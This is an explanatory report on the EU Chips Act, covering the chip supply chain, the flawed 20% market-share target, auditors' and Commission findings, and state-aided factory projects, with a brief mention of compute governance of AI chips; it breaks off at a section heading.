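# The EU Chips Act: its results and its lessons for securing and governing AI chips

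## Chips, their supply chain and the 2023 Act

The Chips Act (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1781*) is a European Union law to strengthen the design and manufacture of computer chips in Europe. It took effect on 21 September 2023. Under the Act, the EU funds shared research facilities, national governments may subsidise certain new factories, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can intervene when chips run short. The Commission measures the results against a target for the EU to produce 20% of the world's most advanced chips, by value, by 2030. In June 2026 it proposed replacing the Act.

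A chip is a small piece of semiconductor material, usually silicon, that carries an electronic circuit. *Chips act 2.0* (Ragonnaud and Brévière, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, sorts chips into logic chips, which calculate, memory chips, which store data, and a mixed remainder that includes voltage regulators and optical sensors. World chip sales were $795.6 billion in 2025, 26.2% more than the year before, according to *Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026* (2026) by WSTS, the industry's statistics organisation. Logic and memory chips made up two-thirds of that. Sales have since grown much faster, passing $1 trillion in the first eight months of 2026, according to Evertiq's *Global chip sales top $1 trillion in first eight months of 2026* (2026). In June, WSTS forecast that memory would make up more than half of the 2026 total. Europe makes almost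 no memory, so a European producer of other chips can increase its sales and still lose share of the world market.

### Nodes, and who needs which

Chip makers divide their manufacturing processes into generations, or nodes, named in nanometres (nm), or millionths of a millimetre. The number once gave the size of a part of the transistor, the tiny switch used to build circuits. Today it is a label for a level of performance and density, and no part of a "3 nm" chip has to measure 3 nm. A smaller number still means more transistors in the same area and more calculation per watt. Chips from nodes of 7 nm or below are usually called leading-edge, and those from nodes of 28 nm or above are called mature. Official documents vary in the threshold they use for the leading edge. Ragonnaud and Brévière include everything below 10 nm, while the EU's 2030 target applies only below 5 nm.

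An AI laboratory trains a model by multiplying large tables of numbers on thousands of processors at once. Electricity and hardware make up most of the cost, so the laboratory wants AI chips (processors built for this arithmetic) from the newest node available, which do more calculation per watt. The typical car chip, by contrast, is a microcontroller, a small processor with its own memory and connections on a single piece of silicon, which might run a window motor or a brake. It has to be cheap and reliable and stay in production for many years, and a process of 40 to 90 nm meets these needs well. Electric cars also need power chips, which switch high voltages. The material of these chips matters more than the node, so manufacturers are moving from plain silicon to silicon carbide.

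Leading-edge and older chip plants cannot replace each other. A leading-edge plant costs $20 to 30 billion and has to run near full capacity to earn that back, which it could never do by making microcontrollers for car windows and brakes. An older plant cannot make AI processors. A government that wants to secure chips therefore has to decide which users' chips to secure.

### From design software to data centre

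Engineers begin an AI chip by laying out and testing its billions of transistors with electronic design automation (EDA) software. Two US companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and Siemens EDA, which has a European parent, held over 75% of the market for this software in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026). Europe's position is weaker than Siemens's ownership suggests, because US export rules can potentially reach its tools. Siemens acquired most of them when it bought the American firm Mentor Graphics, and their intellectual property is of American origin.

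The companies that use these tools to design AI chips are mostly American as well. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) lists Nvidia, the leader, along with AMD and Broadcom. Nvidia and AMD are fabless, meaning they design and sell chips but own no factories (fabs). One firm holds 86% of the AI accelerator market, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain. American vendors supplied 96% of the AI chips sold in the EU in 2024, and the European Commission calls European capacity to design leading-edge chips for mass production "virtually non-existent".

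The finished design goes to a fab, which prints many copies of it onto a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. Japan supplies about half of the world's wafers, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025). Japanese firms also sell around 90% of photoresist, the light-sensitive film that coats the wafer before printing. Europe also has some strong suppliers. Wacker of Germany is among the leading makers of silicon for wafers. Merck of Germany and Air Liquide of France together hold more than half of the market for advanced precursors, the chemicals a fab uses to build layers a few atoms thick.

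In lithography, a machine projects light through a mask that carries the circuit pattern, and the light changes the film where it lands. The fab then etches or fills the exposed lines and repeats the process for the next layer. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light and can reach about 7 nm if the fab exposes the same layer several times. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes EUV machines. EUV lithography is Europe's one real chokepoint, a step in the supply chain with so few suppliers that they or their governments can deny others access to it. European firms sell about 92% of all lithography equipment. In the wider market for wafer-making machines, though, the United States leads with about 40%, followed by Japan and South Korea, and the EU's share is in single digits. ASML's machines are useful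 only alongside American and Asian tools, and the US and Dutch governments both have a say in where ASML may sell them.

Most fabless companies take their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. In 2023 Taiwan had 77% of the world's foundry capacity at 7 nm and below and South Korea had the other 23%, according to data that the European Commission took from the market researcher IDC. These figures cover only capacity that outside customers can hire, so they leave out Intel's plant at Leixlip in Ireland. That plant has an estimated capacity of 35,000 wafers a month and runs a process called Intel 3, which Intel uses for its own products. The EU therefore had leading-edge manufacturing in 2023, but European chip designers could not buy any of that capacity.

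The 2023 split is also a little out of date. Plants in the United States have since begun production with support from the US CHIPS Act, a 2022 subsidy law, but these plants do not necessarily add new suppliers. In mid-2026 the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) still made almost all advanced logic chips, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on verifying AI treaties. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) reports that TSMC earned 74% of its 2025 wafer revenue from processes at 7 nm and below.

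A fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data, so AI chips sit next to high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips with very short, wide connections to the processor. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the US company Micron make practically all of it. Supply falls well short of demand, and the European Commission expects the memory shortage to last until at least 2027. Europe has no significant memory production of any kind.

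Packaging then joins the processor and memory. For most of the industry's history, packaging meant cutting up the wafer, putting each chip in a case and testing it, which was cheap work done in Asia, where labour cost less. For AI chips it has become as critical as the wafer. TSMC's own technique, CoWoS, mounts the processor and its memory stacks side by side on a shared base, and a fault at this stage ruins several expensive parts at once. TSMC does about 90% of this advanced packaging. *Artificial Intelligence* compares how concentrated supply is at each step, using an index that adds up the squares of suppliers' percentage shares, so that a monopoly scores 10,000. High-bandwidth memory scores 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100 and EUV lithography 10,000. None of the twenty largest independent packaging and testing companies has its headquarters in the EU, and many chips from European fabs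 travel to Asia for this last step.

Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron, both Taiwanese, build the packaged chips into servers, and the servers go to data centres. By then American, Japanese, Dutch, Taiwanese and Korean firms have all contributed to the product, which could not have been made if any one of them had dropped out.

Europe's strengths lie mostly outside this route. Its companies are good at microcontrollers, analogue chips, sensors and power devices, which cars and industrial machines need, and EU fabs have a solid base for making them at 40 to 90 nm. Its research institutes, above all imec in Belgium, develop processes that foundries elsewhere later put into production. Even so, the EU imported €43.6 billion of the €55 billion in chips it consumed in 2024, not counting chips that arrived inside finished phones or servers.

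The supply chain's concentration worries buyers, but it also makes it feasible for regulators to track chips from the factory onwards. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models, and compute governance means using the supply, location or use of AI chips to observe or regulate AI development. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that chips suit this purpose better than data or algorithms do, because large clusters are hard to hide, sellers can withhold physical chips, computing power is easy to measure, and few firms control the key steps in the supply chain.

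### How the Act came about

The EU had already tried to raise Europe's share of chip production before the Chips Act. In 2013 the Commission published a strategy to reverse the decline in that share and bring it closer to Europe's share of the world economy within a decade, which would have meant doubling the value of European output. An industry group then calculated that this would take €50 to 60 billion of public investment, to bring about more than €200 billion of investment in total. EU and national budgets were to provide only €8.9 billion of the public part, and most of the rest was to come from European Investment Bank loans.

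European capacity grew by 63% between 2012 and 2022, but capacity in the rest of the world grew faster. According to the European Court of Auditors, the EU had about 10% of world production in 2013 and around 9% of manufacturing capacity in 2020. Europe's share of the industry's capital spending fell more sharply, from around 10% in 2000 to 4% in 2010, and was no higher at the end of the 2010s.

From early 2020 the pandemic closed factories and delayed shipments, and the chip shortage that followed hit car makers hardest. German car output in 2021 was 34% below its 2019 level and back to that of 1975, according to the Commission's evaluation of the Act, annexed to its *Impact Assessment Report* (2026). The shortage cost the European car industry more than €100 billion over 2021 and 2022.

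The car makers lacked mature chips. When the Commission asked European companies in 2022 which chips they would need up to 2024, most of the demand was for nodes of 65 to 90 nm. Only 43 companies answered, so the exact proportions mean little, but national authorities and chip makers told the European Court of Auditors the same. The crisis that gave the Act its political momentum thus concerned different chips from those in its headline target. The target still addresses a real risk, Europe's dependence on Taiwan for advanced chips, which is growing as AI spreads. But that risk is separate from the car makers' shortage and calls for different factories.

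The Commission presented its package on 8 February 2022, during the shortage. Citing urgency, it did not carry out a full impact assessment or a public consultation. It also had not fully evaluated the 2013 strategy. The auditors' sharpest criticism is that the Commission never worked out why that strategy had failed to raise Europe's share, so the new plan could fail in the same way. The Commission did conclude that the old strategy had paid too little attention to factories. The European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, reached a deal on 18 April 2023, according to the chronology on europeansources.info, and signed the law on 13 September.

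### The three pillars

The first pillar, the Chips for Europe Initiative, is meant to build research capacity. Its main element is a set of pilot lines, shared facilities where companies and researchers can test a new process at close to industrial scale before anyone commits to mass production. It also covers work on quantum chips, an online platform with design tools, and a network of advice centres in the member states. The Chips Joint Undertaking, a partnership of the Commission, participating states and industry associations, runs all of these. The European Innovation Council and the European Investment Bank group run a separate Chips Fund for start-ups and smaller firms.

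The second pillar concerns factories, and the EU itself puts almost no money into it. EU law normally restricts state aid, public money that a member state gives to a company, because it distorts competition between countries. The pillar lets the Commission approve such aid for a first-of-a-kind facility, a chip plant that brings to the EU a process or product not yet present there. A new material or a more energy-efficient process can qualify, as can a smaller node, so a plant for silicon carbide power chips can be as eligible as one for AI processors. National governments decide whether to pay and how much, and the Commission can only approve or reject the aid. It has no mandate to steer national subsidies towards a common plan.

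The third pillar is monitoring and crisis response, which had no counterpart in the 2013 strategy. The Commission runs it in consultation with the European Semiconductor Board, which the Commission chairs and which is made up of senior officials from all member states. In normal times, they map the supply chain and watch for signs of trouble. If the EU formally declares a crisis, the Commission can demand information from companies, require subsidised plants to fill certain orders first, and buy chips jointly for several countries. This pillar was supposed to deliver the soonest of the three, but in 2025 the European Court of Auditors found that the pillar's mechanisms were still at a very early stage.

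## The 20% target and the size of the shortfall

None of the Act's three pillars has its own numerical goal. The Act lists nine indicators for the research pillar, such as the number of active advice centres, but sets no target values for them. The European Court of Auditors pointed out that the factory pillar has no indicators and the crisis pillar has no clear timetable. The Commission still needed a way to measure success, so in a staff paper of May 2022 it used the existing 20% target, which officially covers "cutting-edge and sustainable" chips.

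### A doubling from the wrong baseline

The target predates the Act. The Commission set it in the Digital Compass, its March 2021 plan for Europe's digital economy, and the EU wrote it into law in 2022 as part of its Digital Decade programme. The Compass defined cutting-edge chips as those made at nodes below 5 nm, and sustainable chips as those ten times more energy-efficient than the standard of 2021.

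The 20% target had some logic, because it roughly matched Europe's share of chip use. According to the European Commission's evaluation of the Act, the region made up 20% of the end-user market in 2021, while companies based in the EU accounted for about 9% of world chip production. But those figures cover all chips, and the target covers only the most advanced ones, which most of European industry hardly buys.

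The baseline was a worse problem. The Commission presented the target as a doubling from 10% in 2020, but that 10% was EU-headquartered companies' share of revenue across the whole value chain, which included ASML's lithography machines as well as chips. By the target's own definition, Europe was starting from zero. Only two companies in the world made chips at 5 nm in 2020, one in Taiwan and one in South Korea, and the European Court of Auditors found that the EU had no manufacturing below 22 nm.

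The Commission also never made clear what each country should contribute, although national governments would have to provide most of the public money. Under the Digital Decade programme, every government submits a roadmap towards the targets. The auditors visited Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, chosen partly for their chip clusters. None of their roadmaps gave a national contribution to the 20% target, and none of the three governments had a strategy for increasing leading-edge manufacturing.

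A full impact assessment might have caught these faults, but the Commission skipped it, citing urgency. The staff paper it published instead came three months after the proposal and did not examine trade-offs or alternative measures. The auditors were not convinced by the claim of urgency. Many actions under the 2013 strategy had been aimed at 2020, so the Commission should have been working on a replacement before the shortage began.

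### Four times the output

If Europe makes 10 of the world's 100 units and world output doubles to 200, Europe must make 40 units, four times as many as before, to reach a 20% share. According to its evaluation, the Commission made this calculation and accepted that Europe would have to quadruple its output. Quadrupling output in ten years requires growth of about 15% a year, while a market that doubles in that time grows by about 7% a year. Without a new law, the Commission expects the revenues of EU chip companies to grow by 7.7% a year up to 2030, which would roughly keep pace with such a market.

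The market has since grown much faster than that. It was worth about $555 billion in 2021, and WSTS now forecasts more than $1.5 trillion for 2026. A region would need more than five times its 2021 sales to double its 2021 share of a market that size, and 2030 is still four years away. Much of the growth is in memory and AI processors, which Europe barely makes.

The planned factories fall far short of a fourfold increase. The European Commission expects EU manufacturing capacity to rise by 30%, from 1.07 million wafers a month in 2023 to 1.39 million in 2030. This is a forecast by the market researcher IDC and depends on the new plants opening as planned, although the Commission's impact assessment of June 2026 in one place describes the increase as already achieved. The evaluation annexed to the assessment puts the increase at over 38%, also citing IDC.

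The evaluation projects that world capacity will grow at a similar pace, which would leave Europe's share at around 8%. A 2024 study by Boston Consulting Group and the US Semiconductor Industry Association, which the European Court of Auditors cites, also forecasts a European share of 8% in 2030, compared with 13% in 2010 and 7% in 2020. If 1.39 million wafers a month is 8% of the world total, 20% would be roughly 3.5 million.

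Wafer counts are a crude measure of progress towards a target expressed in value, because a wafer of AI processors sells for far more than a wafer of microcontrollers. A few leading-edge plants would add more to Europe's share of value than many mature ones, which is a reasonable argument for aiming at the leading edge. But most of the planned capacity is for relatively mature nodes, so the European Commission concedes that Europe's share of world chip revenue may fall even if its share of wafers holds steady.

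### What the forecasts measure

Critics usually compare the target with a forecast that the EU's share will rise from 9.8% in 2022 to 11.7% in 2030. IDC produced the forecast for the Commission, which published it in July 2024. Like the faulty baseline, it measures the share of revenue across the value chain. The European Court of Auditors criticised the Commission for starting from that measure, then used it to show how far Europe would fall short. The Court's comparison uses the same measure throughout, but that measure is not the share of leading-edge production that the law describes.

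A newer IDC forecast, in the European Commission's impact assessment, no longer shows the small rise and puts the EU's share at 11.7% in 2023 and 11.6% in 2030. Within that flat total, European companies' share of the equipment market grows from 27.9% to 33.5%, mainly because of ASML, while their share of the chip market shrinks from 10.1% to 9.6%. Their share of the foundry business, which Europe would need if it wanted to make AI chips for outside designers, drops from 0.9% to 0.5%. The total includes equipment sales, so Europe's share rises when ASML sells a machine to a new plant in Taiwan, even though Europe makes no more chips.

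The measure also depends on who owns a plant rather than where it is, so a German company's plant in Asia adds to it and a Taiwanese company's plant in Germany does not. Subsidising a foreign chip maker to build in Europe could therefore improve a government's security of supply without changing the figure.

IDC's figures for earlier years fall from 9.9% in 2019 to 8.9% in 2021. The 2023 starting point of 11.7% may be high in good part because the memory market was weak that year, which would have raised the share of any region that makes little memory. The memory boom of 2026 should have the opposite effect.

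| What the share measures | Starting point | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Target: chips below 5 nm made in the EU, by value | None in 2020 | 20% (goal) |
| Revenue of EU companies across the value chain, 2024 forecast | 9.8% in 2022 | 11.7% |
| The same measure, forecast in the 2026 impact assessment | 11.7% in 2023 | 11.6% |
| Revenue of EU companies from chips alone | 10.1% in 2023 | 9.6% |
| Manufacturing capacity located in the EU | About 8% | About 8% |

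These forecasts could still prove too high, because European companies mostly sell the kinds of chip that are expected to grow slowly. The European Commission cites a McKinsey projection that sales of AI logic chips will grow by 18 to 29% a year between 2023 and 2030, while sales of most other kinds, excluding China, will grow by around 3%. The market researcher IBS expects AI-related products to make up over 70% of the chip market by 2030.

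Europe has some leading-edge production today under the law's definition, because Intel's process at Leixlip is below 5 nm. But Intel announced the first use of EUV machines there in September 2023, the month the Act took effect, so it had planned and built the plant well before. The auditors counted 13 current or potential plants that would qualify as first-of-a-kind under the Act. Only two were for chips below 5 nm, and the chip maker behind them had already put both on hold.

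Another figure close to 20% is the share of the EU's own chip consumption that EU production covers. The European Commission puts it at 22% for 2024, though its euro figures (€43.6 billion imported out of €55 billion consumed) give about 21%. This share is a better guide to dependence than a share of world output, but it can also be distorted. A chip from a European fab that goes to Asia for packaging can count as an import when it comes back, which makes Europe look more dependent than it is. Leaving out the chips inside imported phones and servers makes Europe look less dependent than it is.

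The Commission's best argument for the Act's effect on market share is a 2024 IDC study. According to the Commission, the study found that Europe's share of value-chain revenue would have fallen from 8.5% to 5.9% without the Act. If that is right, the Act has prevented a serious decline, which would be a real achievement even though the target was much higher. But any such estimate depends on a guess about which factories companies would have built without subsidies, and the European Court of Auditors warns that some public money may go to investments that would have happened anyway. The 8.5% also matches none of the starting points in the table, so subtracting 5.9% from 11.7% does not give the Act's effect.

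### Money for holding on

In February 2022, the month the Commission proposed the Act, ASML published an estimate that Europe would need $66 billion of capital spending by 2030 to keep an 8% share of chip production, and $264 billion to reach 20%. The second figure was much higher because Europe had so little advanced chip production to build on. ASML sells machines to chip factories and so has an interest in high estimates, but it also knows what factories cost.

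The Chips Act package was supposed to bring about at least €43 billion of policy-driven investment by 2030 and a similar amount of private investment, or €86 billion in all. At the European Court of Auditors' exchange rate, ASML's estimates are €63 billion to keep Europe's share at 8% and €251 billion to raise it to 20%. The package was thus large enough to maintain the 8% share, but it was only about a third of what the 20% target would require. The capacity forecasts have Europe staying at around 8%, as one would expect with a budget of that size.

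The world's top chip manufacturers budgeted about €405 billion of investment for 2020 to 2023 alone, almost five times what the Act was meant to mobilise up to 2030. TSMC, Samsung and Intel accounted for 60% of this, and of the three only TSMC had significant investment plans under way in the EU at the time of the audit. The industry association SEMI expects the EU to receive €147 billion of the €2,162 billion in capital spending worldwide up to 2032. That is about 7%, too little for it to reach 20% of output.

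The Commission is responsible for only about €4.5 billion of the €86 billion, so it is accountable for a target but has little money to pursue it.

The Chips Act is raising money faster than planned while the forecast share stays flat, which suggests that the plan was too small for its target from the beginning. The European Commission's evaluation found that close to 80% of the planned €43 billion appeared to be committed by late 2025, with roughly 40% of the time elapsed. Slow spending therefore does not explain the shortfall, though the committed projects still have to be built and some will fail.

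### The auditors' verdict and the Commission's own

In an April 2025 report, the European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, found reasonable progress in carrying out the Act but judged the strategy "very unlikely to be sufficient" to reach 20%. The auditors reviewed EU and national policy from May 2013 to July 2024 and examined ten projects in detail. They also interviewed officials, industry associations and 14 of the largest recipients of public money (eight chip makers, two equipment makers and four research organisations).

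The sample covers only large recipients in a few countries, and smaller companies might have judged the research pillar differently. The conclusion about the target hardly depends on this sample, because it is based on market share calculations, investment figures and a forecast from the Commission's contractor.

The auditors recommended an urgent "reality check" in 2025 to establish whether the Act's targets were still realistic given the available resources, global competition and factors such as energy costs. Quick corrections and systematic monitoring should follow. They also recommended starting to prepare the next chip strategy by 2026, with clear and realistic objectives, deadlines and a coordinated approach across the EU.

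The Commission has acted on the second. It opened a public consultation in September 2025 and proposed a new law in June 2026. It has done less on the first. It published an evaluation alongside the new proposal, but the Act already required one by September 2026. The evaluation reports the forecast of 8% and notes that several of the people consulted cared more about keeping a minimum of capacity and skills in Europe than about a 20% share. But the Commission does not mention the 20% target in its conclusions, so it does not directly answer the auditors' main question.

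For the evaluation, the Commission and an outside contractor collected 103 replies to the public consultation, 209 responses to a call for evidence and 64 survey responses. They also held 17 interviews and 17 workshops. The evaluation covers the period up to the end of November 2025 and looks mostly at outputs and short-term effects, because there was little else to assess yet. The Commission calls the limitations "rather marginal", but this seems to understate them, because only seven industrial users of chips answered the survey, although the chip shortage they faced was the reason for the Act.

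The approval rates in the evaluation also look better than they are. 62% of respondents said that the factory pillar met its objectives partially or fully, but only 5% chose "fully". For the research pillar, the total was 89%, including 13% who chose "fully". Many respondents work for companies and institutes that could receive money under the Act or its successor.

In its written conclusions, the European Commission credits the Act with quickly building a policy framework and research facilities and with attracting a lot of investment. It also admits that Europe still depends on foreign suppliers, particularly for advanced nodes, and that its sovereignty "has not yet materially improved". It blames this mainly on economic conditions and less on how officials ran the Act. European companies struggle to turn research into mass production and to raise private money for expansion, and too few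 European customers want advanced chips.

The Commission concludes from this that future policy should connect pilot lines to factories, create demand as well as supply, make finance easier to obtain and collect better information about supply chains. These lessons are sensible, and the one about demand goes further than the auditors did. None of them covers how to set a target or check progress towards it, although the auditors had criticised both at length.

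### Aspiration and patience

Chip makers and national officials told the European Court of Auditors that they saw the 20% target as an aspiration and did not expect Europe to reach it. An ambitious target can still help by giving ministers a reason to find money and investors a sign that a government is serious, and investment in European chip factories did rise sharply after 2022. On this view, whether the final share is 12% or 20% matters little as long as the target raised it.

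The Commission, though, chose the 20% target as its measure of the Act's success and set no other adequate measure. Without interim targets or national contributions, nobody could tell in 2024 or 2025 whether the policy was on track. The target also provided no basis for choosing between chips for AI and chips for cars. The trade association DigitalEurope wants future targets to "reflect strategic relevance, not production quotas", and the car makers' shortage of mature chips supports that view.

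The Commission also argues, rightly, that it was too early to expect new factories to add to Europe's output. Its evaluation estimates that a plant takes two to five years to go from ground-breaking to volume production, and data collection ended little more than two years after the Act took effect. A fair judgement of the Act's effect on security of supply will have to wait until around 2030, when most of the approved plants should be running.

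This defence does not work for the target itself. The forecast of an 8% share in 2030 already assumes that the approved projects become operational, so waiting for them will not improve it. Long construction times also make it harder to add new capacity by then. The European Court of Auditors estimates that a chip plant takes four to five years to build, so one approved in 2025 might not begin production until 2030. Any plant that a new law helps to finance will begin production even later.

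## Public money for factories: what was approved, built and cancelled

Most of the money for new European chip factories had to come from national governments and the companies building them. By mid-November 2026 the Commission had approved about €15.3 billion of state aid for 21 projects under the principles of the Chips Act. Most of that aid goes to plants that make chips for cars, power supplies and industrial machines. The only subsidised factory that would have made leading-edge chips for outside customers was Intel's planned plant in Magdeburg, Germany, which Intel cancelled in July 2025.

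### Who was to pay

The European Court of Auditors broke down the €43 billion of policy-driven investment in the Chips Act package by who controls it. The Commission and the Chips Joint Undertaking manage about €4.5 billion, which pays for research and start-ups, not factories. Other EU funds add €1.4 billion, and the Chips Fund is meant to attract €2.1 billion from investors. Member states were to provide the remaining €35.3 billion. Of this, €21.9 billion was for first-of-a-kind factories and €8.1 billion for an Important Project of Common European Interest (IPCEI), a joint project for which several governments may give aid. Most of the rest matches the EU's research money.

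Some of the national money for factories came from the EU budget, although the governments that received it chose which factories to fund. Italy gave STMicroelectronics €292 million for a plant in Catania under its national recovery plan, which draws on the EU's post-pandemic recovery fund. The auditors point out that the €43 billion estimate excludes this fund.

The European Commission can only approve or reject national aid, so no one could direct how the total was spent. In the evaluation annexed to its *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), the Commission admits that it could not set priorities among technologies, nodes or locations. Companies often chose a site based on how much the national government would pay. The Commission also warns of subsidy races between member states and a patchwork of national projects.

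The Commission also knew little about what happened to the money. The European Court of Auditors found that governments and companies have no duty to report to the Commission on the progress of a subsidised factory. Officials tracked planned investments through press releases, ongoing negotiations and notifications from national authorities. They had no information on what governments had paid to each IPCEI project. About 20 Commission staff work on the Act, while the US CHIPS Act office began with around 120.

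These funding figures leave out tax breaks. Between 2018 and 2022, the Netherlands granted two semiconductor companies €3.1 billion in corporate tax reductions, or about €620 million a year. EU funding for the entire Dutch chip industry averaged €66 million a year over a similar period, about a tenth as much, so an official trying to direct European chip policy through the EU budget would have had far less money to work with there.

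National control of funding has some merit. A government spending its own money has a reason to examine a project closely, and the EU budget was far too small to pay for factories. But a government has little reason to pay for a plant in another country, even one that would do more for Europe's chip supply.

### Two legal routes to a subsidy

EU rules normally allow aid for manufacturing only in economically weaker "assisted regions". Before the Chips Act, a government that wanted to subsidise a chip factory elsewhere mostly had to use an Important Project of Common European Interest (IPCEI). These projects can cover research and development and first industrial deployment, the stage between a pilot line and full mass production. IPCEI work has to be new worldwide, whereas the Act's "first-of-a-kind" factories only have to be new in the EU and can receive aid for ordinary volume production.

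The first microelectronics IPCEI, approved in 2018, gave €1.9 billion of aid to 32 companies from Austria, France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. According to the European Commission, it made at least two new factories possible, Infineon's €1.6 billion plant in Villach and Bosch's €1 billion plant in Dresden. Bosch called the Dresden plant the biggest single investment in its history and credited the IPCEI. But recipients complained that the procedure was slow, and an evaluation for the German authorities mentioned an approval time of four years.

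The second, approved in 2023, is much larger. It covers 68 projects by 56 companies in 14 member states, with €8.1 billion of aid and an expected €13.7 billion of private investment. Of this combined €21.8 billion, €7.6 billion is for first industrial deployment and the rest, about two-thirds, is for earlier work. The participants agreed on more than 30 indicators of progress, whereas the 2018 decision had none. The European Court of Auditors welcomed the indicators but found it too early to tell how governments would use them.

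### From national offer to grant: ESMC in Dresden

The European Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (ESMC) has received the largest grant under the Act. TSMC leads this joint venture, and its partners are Bosch, Infineon and the Dutch chip maker NXP. They are investing over €10 billion in a plant in Dresden that will make chips at 28/22 and 16/12 nm on 300 mm wafers. Germany is contributing €5 billion, according to Reuters' *EU approves biggest grant yet under Chips Act for TSMC Germany plant*.

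A case begins when a national government offers aid. The government negotiates directly with the company for a project of ESMC's size, but it can hold a competition for smaller ones, as Germany did in November 2024 when it invited proposals from across the chip supply chain. The government then notifies the Commission of the planned aid, usually after informal talks. The Commission's competition department deals with the government, while its technology department assesses the process and the likely benefits for other companies.

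The Commission first asks whether a plant would bring something new to the EU. A plant can meet this test with technology well behind the most advanced in the world. TSMC has made 16 nm chips in Taiwan for more than a decade, but ESMC will offer European designers a process that they could previously buy only abroad.

The next test is the incentive effect: the company must show that it would not make the investment in Europe without the aid. The Commission then checks that the aid does not exceed the funding gap, which is the amount the project needs to become worthwhile. In simplified form:

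*funding gap = value of the company's best alternative − value of the European plant without aid*

Both values are expected future income minus costs, discounted to today's money. Suppose a plant costs €10 billion and would earn €6 billion in today's money over its life. Without aid the company would lose €4 billion, so if the alternative is to build nothing, the gap is €4 billion. If the company could instead build in Asia and make a profit of €1 billion, the gap is €5 billion, because a grant of €4 billion would still leave Asia more attractive. The size of the grant therefore depends on the alternative, which the company knows far more about than the Commission does.

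The Commission also weighs the harm to competition against the wider benefits, and companies accept conditions to increase those benefits. The Commission's press release on a June 2026 decision lists a typical set of conditions. QuantumDiamonds, a Munich company, promised to work with universities, open part of its facility to start-ups and small firms, and fill priority orders during a shortage. It will also share profits with Germany if the project earns more than expected, which gives taxpayers some protection if the forecast was too low.

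ESMC has likewise promised to prioritise EU and German orders in a supply crisis, and to serve customers other than its shareholders, especially small firms and start-ups. In October 2025 it became an "open EU foundry", one of two official statuses under the Act. The other, "integrated production facility", is for plants that mainly make their owner's products. Companies with either status get help with permits and must accept priority orders in a crisis.

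Industry representatives told the Commission's evaluators that approval takes 10 to 12 months in the EU, compared with six in South Korea and Taiwan. Approval only permits the government to pay, and the company can still delay or cancel if its customers or finances change.

In late 2025 the European Commission described ESMC as on track, with production due to start in late 2027 and full capacity in 2029. The factory suits European demand, since carmakers and industrial companies use many chips of these sizes. Unlike the Intel factory, it would have been of some use in a shortage like the one in 2021.

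### The first eleven projects

The Commission had approved aid for eleven first-of-a-kind projects by the end of 2025. The amounts below come from its evaluation and include public and private money.

| Company | Place | Investment (€ billion) | Technology | Progress or planned dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STMicroelectronics | Catania, Italy | 0.73 | Silicon carbide wafers | Production from 2027 |
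| STMicroelectronics and GlobalFoundries | Crolles, France | 7.5 | FD-SOI, a low-power process | Joint project reportedly stalled |
| STMicroelectronics | Catania, Italy | 5 | Silicon carbide power chips | Full capacity by 2032 |
| ESMC | Dresden, Germany | Over 10 | Logic chips, 28/22 and 16/12 nm | Under construction; production from late 2027 |
| Silicon Box | Novara, Italy | 3.2 | Advanced packaging | Full capacity in 2033 |
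| Infineon | Dresden, Germany | 3.54 | Power and analogue/mixed-signal chips | Official status since October 2025 |
| ams Osram | Premstätten, Austria | 0.567 | CMOS, the standard silicon process | Full capacity in 2030 |
| Ephos | Milan, Italy | Not disclosed | Glass chips that use light | Aid approved |
| onsemi | Rožnov, Czechia | 1.64 | Silicon carbide power chips | Operations by 2027 |
| GlobalFoundries | Dresden, Germany | Not disclosed | FD-SOI and mixed power/logic chips | Aid approved |
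| X-Fab | Erfurt, Germany | Not disclosed | Advanced packaging | Aid approved |

None of these plants can make a current AI processor for a data centre. ESMC in Dresden comes closest, with the 16 and 12 nm TSMC processes used for Nvidia's main data-centre processors of 2016 and 2017. A European company could in principle have a simple AI chip made there, perhaps for a car or a camera, but for training large models such a chip would be about a decade behind.

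The European Commission says Silicon Box's plant in Novara will support chips for AI, data centres and supercomputers. The plant will package processors that would still have to be made elsewhere, and it is seven years from full capacity. If it succeeds, Europe will gain a second source for packaging, which is a difficult step, but will still depend on Taiwan for fabrication.

### Smaller grants since 2026

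The Commission approved ten more projects between May and November 2026. Their aid totals about €1.4 billion, or €140 million per project, compared with an average of almost €1.3 billion for the first eleven. Among the recipients whose products are known, most supply materials or machines to chip factories.

In the first pair of grants, Germany gave €222 million to the optics company Zeiss for a plant in Oberkochen and €66 million to Zadient for one in Bitterfeld, according to GTAI's *EU Approves Nine-Figure German Chip Support* (2026). Zadient will make ultra-pure silicon carbide, the raw material for power chips. Aid for QuantumDiamonds, whose inspection machines use quantum sensors to look inside modern chips, followed in June. In July the Commission approved four German grants totalling €659 million. More than half, €353 million, goes to Element 3-5 in Baesweiler. The European Commission's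 *Commission approves €659 million German State aid for four new semiconductor facilities* describes the company as a small or medium-sized enterprise.

Germany provided nine of the ten grants and Austria provided the other. Austria is paying Infineon €319 million to upgrade its Villach plant, as The Brussels Times' *EU greenlights €319m Austrian aid for trailblazing semiconductor upgrade* (2026) reported in October. Infineon makes gallium nitride power chips there on 200 mm wafers and will move to 300 mm wafers, which each yield more than twice as many chips. These chips convert electricity with little loss, so AI data centres are one market for them. The most recent approvals are €43.5 million for Lidrotec's wafer-cutting machines in Bochum and €14.1 million for Dockweiler's precursor chemicals in Marburg, according to The Brussels Times' *EU greenlights €57.6m German aid to boost chip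 manufacturing race* (2026).

This change addresses a complaint in the Commission's evaluation from makers of equipment and materials, who thought the first-of-a-kind definition too narrow and its criteria too unclear to plan a large investment around. Supporting them makes sense because Europe is already strong in several of these fields and a modest grant can matter more there than in a €10 billion fab, although such support does not directly increase the number of chips Europe makes.

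### How officials reach €80 billion

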